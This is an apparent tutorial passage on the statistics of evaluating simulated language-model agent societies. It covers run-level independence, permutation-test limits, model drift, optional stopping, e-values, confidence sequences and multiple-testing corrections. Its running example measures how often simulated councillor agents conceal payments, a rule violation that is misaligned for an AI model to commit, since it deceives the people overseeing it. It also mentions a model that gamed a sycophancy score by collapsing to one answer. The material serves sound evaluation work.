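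A shift in the average is not evidence for the title's claim about independence, because the agents could still be independent of one another if conversation changed them all by a similar amount in every run. If they were dependent, agents in the same run would resemble each other more than agents in different runs. On this questionnaire they hardly did, with estimated correlations of −0.08 and 0.03 with conversation, and 0.13 and 0.04 without it. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but they give no sign that conversation made the agents' scores more alike. The agents' wording is better evidence of dependence, since the language of agents who talked to each other became more similar over the 30 rounds, while that of the solo agents did not.

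The experiment does not show that eight agents always provide much less information than eight independent observations. Counting runs makes sense because the correlation between agents in the same run depends on the outcome and is unknown beforehand. It is probably higher for a concealed payment, which can involve several councillors in one scheme, than for a personality questionnaire.

### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

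Counting each run as one observation shows how little evidence a small experiment can provide. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. The most extreme outcome is that every result in one condition exceeds every result in the other. This division and the same division with the conditions swapped are 2 of the 20, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 0.10.

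| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested whether the change depended on their memory software. All three runs with conversation exceeded all three without it, so the exact p-value was 0.10. Treating the agents as independent observations gave 0.00000006. An ordinary t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.01, but it assumes that the averages follow a bell curve with equal spread in both conditions, and three runs per condition are too few to check that.

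Using three runs per scenario is not unusual. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies over time, reports averages of three runs per scenario in its opinion-dynamics study. With so few runs, a two-sided exact permutation test between two scenarios cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

In a sweep the threshold is also lower. The simplest correction for 120 tests divides 0.05 by 120, giving about 0.0004. A comparison of five runs with five can never pass it, and eight with eight can pass only if the two sets of results overlap barely or not at all. Results that can only be 0 or 1 need even larger differences. If one configuration of the town council has no violations in 50 runs, another needs at least 12 in 50 to pass, compared with 6 for a single uncorrected test. This is one reason to run fewer configurations more times each.

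The limit applies to comparisons between conditions. A test against a fixed rate can give a tiny p-value with very few runs. If the true rate were 2%, for example, the probability of three violations in three independent runs would be 0.000008.

### Dependence between configurations

Each of the town council's six scenarios appears in 20 of the 120 configurations. Each configuration has its own runs, so this repetition does not affect claims about those particular configurations. But if a claim such as "pressure makes councillors conceal payments" is meant to cover other pressure scenarios too, the unit of observation is the scenario. Three scenarios apply pressure and three do not, so the smallest p-value an exact test can give is 0.10, even with 3,000 runs on each side.

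Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how much the choice of unit can change a result. Language models decided how much to invest in a startup, and only the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave more money to founders with French names than to those with White American names. A year later the difference had disappeared. When each of the 5,400 calls per date was counted as independent, the change had a corrected p-value below 0.001. But each group had only six names, and some names attract more money than others for reasons unrelated to origin. When the name was the unit instead, the corrected p-value was 0.13.

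Results from different configurations are also not independent when the same judge scores them. If the judge accepts "things are settled" as a disclosure, and councillors say this mostly in the scenario with the contractor's cousin, then all 20 configurations with that scenario will look safer than they are. Because they share one mistake, they may seem to confirm one another. Messing found that more data does not shrink this kind of error. Shared errors also make false discoveries occur in groups, which some correction procedures handle better than others.

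### When pairing helps

Shared conditions can also make a comparison more precise. For n pairs of runs, one from configuration A and one from configuration B, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if runs that go badly under A also tend to go badly under B. Pairing then reduces the variance, provided the researcher analyses the differences within pairs.

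The simplest way to do this is to compare two prompt wordings under the same persona sets and scenarios, subtracting one rate from the other within each of the 24 combinations. This cancels differences between scenarios. It also cancels a judge's error if the error is the same under both wordings, although Crayton's results show that it may not be.

Another way is to start both runs from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared randomness to compare models on standard benchmarks and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The gain depends on the models being similar. With a shared seed, two identical models would give identical answers, so any difference in the answers would come from a difference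 between the models.

A long simulation is much harder to pair. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether the vaccine works uses up one random number for each vaccinated person. Every later event then gets a different number than it would have had, so the epidemics with and without the vaccine diverge even though the vaccine does nothing. They solve this by tying each random number to a specific event, such as "agent 3 meets agent 7 on day 12", instead of to its place in the sequence.

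In the town council, one extra word in a councillor's first message would shift the sequence of random numbers in the same way. Tying each random number to a specific event would help less than in an epidemic model, because every later prompt would also contain different text. The benefit is even smaller when violations are rare. If the true rates are 10% and 1%, even the best possible pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by only 18%. For most such comparisons, independent seeds and more runs are the safer choice.

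### When the model changes during the sweep

Even the same seed may not reproduce a run on a company-hosted model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a model's internal probabilities vary slightly with the server's hardware and the other requests it is processing. These fluctuations are mostly harmless noise around a stable average.

The average result can also shift if a hosted model changes during a study. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. They found 37 likely unannounced changes. The provider with the highest rate averaged 2.2 changes per model per year. At that rate, a 500-hour sweep of one model would have about a 12% chance of including at least one change.

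Facchini's investment study shows that behaviour can differ as well. GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed significantly between 2025 and 2026 (p = 0.005), although the prompts and the dated version name were the same. Over five weeks in 2026, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, while Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew by about a quarter. Facchini cannot tell whether the providers changed the models or only the way they served them. In one of Zheng and colleagues' smaller comparisons, the runs with and without conversation used different DeepSeek version names, so the difference in results may partly reflect a difference between models.

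If the researcher finishes all the runs with one wording before starting the next, and the provider changes the model partway through, the change will look like an effect of wording. It is better to run every configuration once in random order, then every configuration a second time, and so on, so that any change affects all of them about equally. The researcher should also record the model version the provider reports for each call, and can repeat one reference configuration throughout the sweep to detect changes that the version name does not reveal. Hosting an open-weight model on the researcher's own machines prevents unannounced changes, but limits the study to models whose weights are public.

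## Stopping when the result looks clear

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chose the number of runs before starting. When runs are slow and expensive, it is tempting to watch the results arrive and stop once they look clear. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened in a well-known psychology study of "power posing". The team tested people in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5, checking the result along the way. The lead author later disowned the finding and explained that this had seemed like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

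Statisticians call this optional stopping. It can mislead a researcher who has only one configuration and never changes it.

### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated what happens when two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data at a 5% threshold.

| Number of looks | Chance that at least one is significant |
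|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A researcher who checks the p-value as data come in, with no limit on the number of checks, is certain to find a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect. This is because the p-value rises and falls by chance, and the researcher stops only when it is low.

Suppose the true violation rate in the town council is 2% and the researcher computes a p-value after every run. A violation in the first run would already give a p-value of 0.02. Over 50 runs, the chance that at least one p-value is 0.05 or less is about 10%, compared with 1.8% for a single test at run 50. If the researcher tests only after every tenth run, the chance is 5.7%.

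Pocock's remedy is a stricter p-value threshold at each look, 0.0158 for five looks and 0.0106 for ten. His example is a lymphoma trial with five analyses. By the last one, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

This works well if the researcher decides the number of looks in advance, but not if the researcher reaches the fifth look with a p-value of 0.02 and then decides to add another 50 runs.

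*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking has one advantage, because the extra data also raise the chance of detecting a true effect. But a researcher can get that advantage without the false positives by using a test designed for continual checking.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two exact hypotheses by asking how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. For the town council, take a violation rate of 10% against a rate of 2%. Each violation multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. After three violations in 15 runs, the ratio is

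5³ × 0.918¹² ≈ 45.

Before the first run, the researcher sets an upper and a lower boundary for the likelihood ratio. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, Wald's formulas put them at 19 and 1/19. The researcher stops when the ratio reaches either boundary, accepting 10% at the upper one and 2% at the lower one. Thirty-five clean runs in a row would reach the lower boundary.

Wald's error rates hold only for this rule applied to these two hypotheses. If the money runs out while the ratio is 6, the test ends without a decision. The guarantee can also fail when researchers use the test for another purpose. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used it to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to a question and accept the leading one. This worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee did not hold, so the paper also developed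 a stopping rule of the kind described next.

### The same number as a bet

The modern approach keeps Wald's ratio but treats it as a gambler's money. Imagine that the researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on every run. A violation multiplies the stake by 5 and a clean run shrinks it to 0.918 of its previous size. If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier for one run is

5p + 0.918(1 − p).

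This equals 1 when p is 2% and is less than 1 when p is lower. The bet is therefore fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so a gambler getting rich is evidence against the null hypothesis.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis allows several distributions, such as all rates up to 2%, the limit must hold for each of them. The stake after any fixed number of runs is an e-value.

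Optional stopping requires something stronger. A stopping time τ is a rule that decides whether to stop after run t using only what has happened up to run t. An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … such that, under every distribution in the null hypothesis,

E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ,

where the outer E means the expected value.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that a sequence of e-values is not always an e-process. Suppose a researcher ignores all earlier runs and reports 5 if the latest run contains a violation and 0.918 if it doesn't. Each run's report is an e-value, but a researcher who stops at the first violation will always report 5. The accumulated stake avoids this because it includes the losses from the clean runs before the violation.

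The stake is an e-process because every bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that came before. No rule for leaving the table can make such a game profitable on average. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, turns this into an error rate:

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

Suppose a gambler leaves as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, the expected stake on leaving would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which the definition rules out. So a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the results and however long they continue.

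With three violations in 15 runs, the stake is 45, and the researcher can stop and conclude that this configuration breaks the rule in more than 2% of runs. If they continued and the next 30 runs were clean, the stake would fall to about 3.5. The rejection at run 15 would still be valid as a 5% test, because Ville's inequality applies to the whole sequence of runs, but a reader would want to know that the stake later fell.

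### What the freedom to stop costs

If the researcher had fixed the number of runs at 15 in advance, three violations would have given an ordinary p-value of 0.003. The betting equivalent is 1/45, or 0.022, which is larger because it accounts for all the other moments at which the researcher could have stopped.

In return, the betting test usually needs fewer runs when the rate is high. The table compares the ordinary test at run 50 with a betting test that stops when the stake reaches 20, or at run 50 if it hasn't reached 20 by then.

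| | Ordinary test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the true rate is 2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Detections if the true rate is 10% | 75% | 70% |
| Average number of runs if the true rate is 10% | 50 | 31 |

This looks like a good trade when runs are expensive. The saved runs can also go to other configurations.

The measured rate at stopping is less reliable than the test result. If the true rate is 10%, the betting test stops by run 24 about 44% of the time, and whenever it does, the measured rate is at least 12.5%. This is similar to the winner's curse, except that the researcher selects a stopping time instead of a configuration.

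Whether the stake grows also depends on the bet. Betting on 10% makes it grow in the long run only if the true rate is above about 5%. At a true rate of 3%, the stake typically shrinks by about 3% per run, and the researcher will probably never find out that the null hypothesis is false. The researcher can also spread the money over several bets or adjust each bet to the results so far. In the simulated audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), bets that adapted to earlier results generally detected failures more often than bets with a fixed alternative. The fastest audits needed only 15 to 25 observations, but in those the auditor already knew where the AI system was weak.

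The researcher has to choose each bet before seeing the run it applies to. Someone who looked at the three violations in 15 runs and only then set the bet for those runs at 20% would report a stake of about 88 instead of 45.

### An interval after every run

Most readers want an estimate as well as a test. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, …, one after each run, such that

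P(p is in C_t for every t) ≥ 0.95.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value p only when the sample size t is chosen in advance. If a researcher keeps computing these intervals as results come in, the chance that at least one of them misses p rises.

An analyst builds a confidence sequence by setting up a separate bet against every possible rate q and keeping the rates for which the stake is still below 20. One of these bets is against the true rate, and by Ville's inequality its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

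Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a version that spreads its money evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 1 and shifts it towards those that fit the results. For k violations in n runs, their formula simplifies to a rule that one can check on a calculator. Keep q if the binomial probability of exactly k violations in n runs at rate q is greater than

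1 / (20(n + 1)).

| Result | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence at that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 12.9% |
| 4 of 50 | 2.2% to 19.2% | 0.9% to 26.1% |
| 40 of 500 | 5.8% to 10.7% | 4.3% to 13.1% |

The confidence sequence's intervals are about 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary ones. With 4 violations in 50 runs, the ordinary interval excludes a violation rate of 2%, but the confidence sequence still includes it. Kueffner and colleagues followed several sequences for 100,000 samples and thought the loss of precision surprisingly small. One of their methods was sometimes more precise than the ordinary interval, but it achieved this by combining many unknown probabilities into one quantity, which can't be done with a single violation rate.

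### Showing that a rate is below a limit

After 50 clean runs, the stake on a 10% rate has fallen to 0.014. This is good evidence against a 10% rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is below 2%. To show that, the researcher has to use a rate of at least 2% as the null hypothesis and bet on a lower rate.

If the bet is on a 0.5% violation rate, each clean run multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each violation cuts it to a quarter. The stake reaches 20 after 198 clean runs, and a single violation along the way raises the total to 290. A bet on exactly 0% needs only 149 clean runs, the same as an ordinary test, but one violation permanently reduces the stake to zero. If the true rate is 1%, even the best fixed bet takes about 960 runs on average to reach 20. Finding a bad configuration takes far fewer runs than clearing a good one. When the true rate is 10%, half of all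 tests detect the problem within 33 runs.

Other kinds of failure may also exist despite a clean record. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use bets to bound the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not seen before. A developer can monitor this bound and stop testing when it is low enough. They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the bound stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions, slightly better than the guaranteed 95%. The bound doesn't account for how bad the unseen failures would be.

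### Getting the same guarantee from fewer samples

Kueffner and colleagues developed their sequences for Markov decision processes, models in which both chance and free choices determine what happens next. The free choices have no probabilities, and ordinary statistical model checking cannot handle them. A program simulates the system, puts intervals around the unknown probabilities, and collects more data if the result is too imprecise. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods used their full error allowance again at every repetition, which invalidates those methods' proofs. With standard intervals and a small enough allowance, some systems are certain to produce at least one interval that misses the true value.

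The new methods needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound tool. Much of the difference came from that tool's inefficiency. When Kueffner and colleagues gave the older step-by-step procedure better intervals and a better schedule, it needed only about 6 times as many samples as the best method on each problem. The whole procedure can't be applied to a town council of language models, which has no manageable list of states, but the sequences for a single probability can be used directly.

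Two other methods deal with benchmarks, where the evaluator has a fixed pool of questions and wants to score as few as possible. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a small language model to predict how the large one will do on every question, then corrects these predictions with real scores. It more often picks questions where the prediction seems likely to be wrong, and it stops when the interval is 0.05 wide.

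| Benchmark | Standard betting method | CELEUS without guesses | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 6,889 scored | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| News topics (AG News) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

CELEUS saves 54% to 62% with the guesses and the targeted choice of questions, and still saves 37% to 46% without them because of how it uses the fixed pool. The paper also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups the questions using the same scores from which it computes the interval. In a simulated test, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although it was supposed to miss at most 5% of the time. CELEUS's interval missed 2.1% of the time.

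CELEUS reduces the number of scores needed but not the number of model runs, because it first computes the large model's answers to the whole pool. For the town council, it could reduce how many traces a person has to read, but somebody would still have to run all the simulations.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, predict each answer from the records of earlier models on the same questions. Bad predictions make the interval shrink more slowly, but it remains valid. In tests on synthetic data, one type of bet did best when the true probabilities were known, and a simpler type did better when the predictions were wrong. No strategy for choosing questions was best in every case, and choosing them uniformly at random often did about as well as more elaborate strategies. A researcher without good predictions therefore loses little by using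 the simpler bet and choosing questions at random.

### Runs, models and judges

All of these guarantees hold only if each bet is fair given the past. This is easy to arrange if every run starts from scratch and counts once, but it fails if the researcher bets on individual councillors. When eight councillors join in one scheme, eight separate bets would multiply the stake by 5⁸, or 390,625, because of a single event. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand price charts, also treats whole episodes as the independent units. It uses the sequence of individual comparisons only for description, because shuffling the comparisons does not make them independent.

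If simulations run in parallel and those with a concealed payment tend to finish sooner, the first results to arrive will contain too many violations. The researcher can avoid this by entering results in the order the runs started.

A hosted model may change partway through the runs. A stake of 20 would then still be evidence that the rate was above 2% at some point, but not necessarily that it still is. The problem is worse for claims that a rate is low, since 198 clean runs with the old model prove nothing about its replacement. Li and colleagues call the task hopeless if the probability can change arbitrarily between observations. Their method works because the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more kinds. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. A researcher who learns of a new model version should start again with a stake of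 1.

Betting does not correct the judge's errors. The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so a true rate of 2% produces a flagged rate of 6.7%. The stake then grows by almost 3% in a typical run and is certain to pass 20 eventually, even though the null hypothesis is true. If the judge's error rates are known, the researcher can test the flagged rate against 6.7% instead of 2%.

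Otherwise someone has to check a random sample of the verdicts. Li and colleagues measured how many human labels and sessions this takes to bring the chance of an unseen failure below 10%. Testing took 3,045 sessions when every session had a correct human label. One way of combining an automatic judge with random checks needed only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. A second way needed 3,297 labels and 6,291 sessions, more of both than labelling every session. Even the first way is a poor choice for a simulated society if a run takes more resources than reading its trace.

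### What the researcher still may not change

A researcher who is free to stop at any time still isn't free to change the prompt, the rubric or the hypothesis along the way. Suppose the researcher got the three violations in 15 runs by running one wording 10 times, seeing two violations, then switching to another wording and seeing one in the next five runs.

| | Violations | Stake |
|---|---|---|
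| First wording | 2 of 10 | 12.6 |
| Second wording | 1 of 5 | 3.6 |
| Both together | 3 of 15 | 45 |

The combined stake is still valid, but only against the hypothesis that both wordings have rates of at most 2%. The researcher can conclude that at least one of them is above 2% but can't say which, since neither stake reaches 20 by itself. Zhou and colleagues allow an auditor to keep switching between groups of test cases because their null hypothesis also covers all the groups together. It is that no sufficiently large group falls below the required standard, and rejecting it does not identify the group that does.

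A researcher who starts a new stake for each wording still needs to correct for multiple testing, because each stake has its own chance of a false alarm. If all 120 configurations have a true rate of 2%, the chance that at least one stake reaches 20 within 50 runs is about 91%.

A new rubric is worse if it changes the scores of finished runs, because the researcher already knows how those runs turned out and can no longer bet on them. A researcher with eight defensible rubrics could compute eight stakes from the same traces and report the largest, but the largest is generally not an e-process.

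The limit of 2% is a partial exception, because a researcher who has computed a confidence sequence from the start can change the limit late in the study. A bet against 2% tests only that limit and lower ones, but a confidence sequence covers all possible rates at once. If the researcher decides that 1% or 5% is more interesting, they can read the answer from the current interval.

### The Bayesian alternative

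In Bayesian statistics, the researcher starts with a prior, a probability for each possible violation rate before the first run, and updates it as results come in. The updated probabilities depend on the data and the prior, not on why the researcher stopped. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does no harm if the prior expresses what the researcher really believed beforehand.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. Suppose the rate can only be 2% or 10%. Three violations in 15 runs favour 10% by the same factor of 45. A researcher who initially thought the two rates equally likely is now 98% sure of the 10% rate, while a colleague who gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance is now 31% sure.

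A standard "neutral" prior can be an even bigger problem. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, the probability that the rate is above 2% is 98% before anyone has run a simulation. A researcher who planned to stop at 95% certainty could stop immediately. Ramdas and colleagues warn about default priors of this kind when the null hypothesis covers a range of rates.

The confidence sequence in the table above starts by spreading its bets evenly over the same range, so in a sense it uses the same prior, but only to decide where to place the bets. A badly chosen prior makes the intervals wider than necessary, but they still contain the true rate with the stated probability. The Bayesian answer is easier to use in a decision because it gives the probability that the rate is too high. The betting method is usually better for a published violation rate, because readers may not share the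 researcher's prior.

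## Controlling false discoveries across many configurations

If every configuration of the town council has a true rate of 2%, a researcher who tests all 120 at the usual 5% threshold has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. To prevent this, the researcher should require stronger evidence for each configuration, and how much stronger depends on what they want to claim.

### Two error rates

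Call a configuration a discovery if the researcher rejects its null hypothesis and reports a rate above 2%. Suppose a sweep yields R discoveries and V of them are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making any false discovery at all:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that the FDR equals the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery, when every null hypothesis is true, because any discovery is then false. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, so a researcher who only needs to control the FDR can usually report more discoveries.

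A claim about one configuration picked out of 120 needs FWER control, because if the claim is wrong, the whole finding is wrong. An example is "Councillors with the bare wording and an approaching election conceal payments in more than 2% of runs." The claim that at least one of these configurations is above the limit also needs FWER control, for the same reason. FDR control suits a list, such as 15 configurations that a developer should look into, because one wrong entry wastes only an afternoon.

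An FDR of 5% is an average over many hypothetical sweeps. The list of discoveries from any one sweep may contain no errors or consist entirely of them, and the procedure does not identify which entries are false. If a researcher controls the FDR but then writes only about the most alarming entry, the 5% does not apply to that claim, because it concerns a single configuration.

### Bonferroni and Holm

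The Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance α equally among the m tests, so each test uses the threshold α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The FWER is therefore at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent.

For 120 configurations and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00042.

| Violations in 50 runs | p-value against a rate of 2% |
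|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.0032 |
| 6 | 0.00048 |
| 7 | 0.00006 |

Six violations fall just short of the threshold, so a configuration needs at least 7, an observed rate of 14%. A configuration with a true rate of 10% will reach 7 violations only 23% of the time.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this without weakening the guarantee. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold. To see why the guarantee still holds, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Before wrongly rejecting one of these, the researcher can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so the threshold for the first wrong rejection is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses produces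 a p-value that small is at most α.

Here are ten invented p-values with the thresholds for α = 0.05. The last column belongs to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
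| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, seven of these configurations would count as significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni and three under Holm. In the 120-configuration sweep, Holm loses this advantage because a configuration with 6 violations would count as significant only after 16 others had.

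### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. It has four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with αk/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the null hypotheses at that rank and at every rank above it in the table.

In the example, the p-value at rank 5 is 0.026, above its threshold of 0.025, but the p-value at rank 6 is 0.028, below its threshold of 0.030. So the researcher reports six discoveries, including the one at rank 5. A common mistake is to stop at the first failure, as Holm's procedure does, and report only four.

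The thresholds rise with rank because a fixed share α allows more false discoveries when more tests pass. If the researcher reports every test with a p-value up to t, chance produces at most about mt false discoveries on average. Setting t = αk/m makes that limit αk, so if k tests pass, at most a share α of them should be false.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a single discovery in the town council still needs 7 violations, because the threshold at rank 1 is the same as Bonferroni's. But two configurations with 6 violations each would both pass, and so would eight with at least 5 each. In model A's sweep, where 12 configurations have a true violation rate of 10% and the others 1%, Bonferroni finds 2.8 of the 12 on average and Benjamini–Hochberg finds 5.6.

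### When the tests depend on one another

The FDR guarantee holds for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that it also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a smaller p-value for a true null hypothesis does not make the other p-values tend to be larger.

Each town-council configuration has its own runs, so its test against 2% is independent of the others. The tests would be dependent if the researcher instead used one configuration as a baseline and tested whether each of the other 119 was worse. A baseline that happened to have few violations would make all 119 look worse at once. The procedure remains valid under this positive dependence, but the false discoveries would be unevenly spread, with none in most sweeps and many in a few.

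Other comparisons violate the condition. If the researcher tests both whether B is worse than A and whether C is worse than B, an unlucky set of runs for B strengthens the evidence for the first claim and weakens it for the second.

For cases like this, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction replaces α with α/ℓ, where

ℓ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum is close to the natural logarithm of m. For 120 tests it is 5.37, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 5% runs the procedure at 0.93%. Without the correction, the procedure guarantees only that the FDR is at most 5.37 × 5%, or about 27%, when the dependence between tests is unknown. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that no smaller factor works in general. The factor covers the worst possible dependence, and most real sweeps are probably far from that.

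### The family of tests

All these procedures need the number m, which means deciding which tests belong together. Statisticians call the set a family.

The family of tests has to include every configuration that the researcher ran and could have reported. Suppose the researcher runs 120 configurations, picks the ten with the most violations and divides 0.05 by 10 instead of 120. A configuration then needs only 5 violations to be significant. If every configuration's true violation rate is 2%, the chance that at least one reaches 5 is 32%.

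It is harder to say whether one sweep should be split into several families. The researcher could treat each of the six scenarios as its own family of 20 configurations and control the error rate at 5% in each. This makes sense if the scenarios answer separate questions for separate readers. But with six families at 5% each, the chance of a false discovery somewhere can reach 26%. A paper whose headline is "we found a scenario in which councillors hide payments" needs one family, because that claim is about the whole sweep.

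A large family can also be too lenient, because easy discoveries relax the thresholds for everything else. Suppose the researcher adds 40 configurations in which the prompt orders the councillors to hide payments, and they obey, so all 40 pass. The next smallest p-value has rank 41 of 160 and a threshold of 0.0128, so an ordinary configuration now needs only 5 violations to pass. With 65 such additions it needs only 4, the same as with no correction. The overall FDR stays below 5% because the obvious discoveries are all true, but nearly all the false ones are among the configurations readers care about.

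In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small language models to stop giving in to users' mistaken opinions. They pooled an unusually large family of 166 significance tests, covering five models, two benchmarks and several training rewards. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% kept the 77 results with p-values of at most 0.0228. On average, no more than about 4 of 77 such discoveries should be false. Bonferroni would have required p-values below 0.0003.

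They used one family because the FDR describes all the comparisons a paper reports. This prevents researchers from choosing the families after seeing the results, and it is more than most papers do. However, the pool mixes strong effects with weak ones. The training worked well on the model used for most of the experiments, but scores on the true/false benchmark barely changed on three of the other four. A reader who cares only about whether the method works on other models can't apply the 5% FDR to those results alone.

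The correction also does not fix every problem with a p-value. One of the significant improvements came from a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that this model scored as less sycophantic because it never changed its answer under pressure. They trained each version only once, so the tests cannot separate the method's effect from chance variation between training runs.

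### The same procedure with e-values

The stakes from the betting tests are e-values, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Wang and Ramdas built a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for them, called e-BH. The researcher sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the highest rank k at which

k × (the k-th largest e-value) ≥ K/α,

and rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values. This controls the FDR under any dependence at all, with no correction factor. The proof is short:

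1. If the researcher reports R discoveries, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR). Rearranged, this is 1/R ≤ αe/K.
2. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the share of discoveries that are false. It therefore adds at most αe/K.
3. The whole share is then at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses.
4. Each of those has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the FDR is at most α.

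Dependence doesn't matter because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are related.

With 120 configurations and α = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 2,400. If the researcher bets on a violation rate of 10% against 2%, 7 violations in 50 runs give an e-value of 2,007, and 8 give about 10,900. A single discovery therefore needs 8 violations, one more than with Bonferroni. The table shows how many configurations must reach a given count before the researcher can report them.

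| Violations in 50 runs | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
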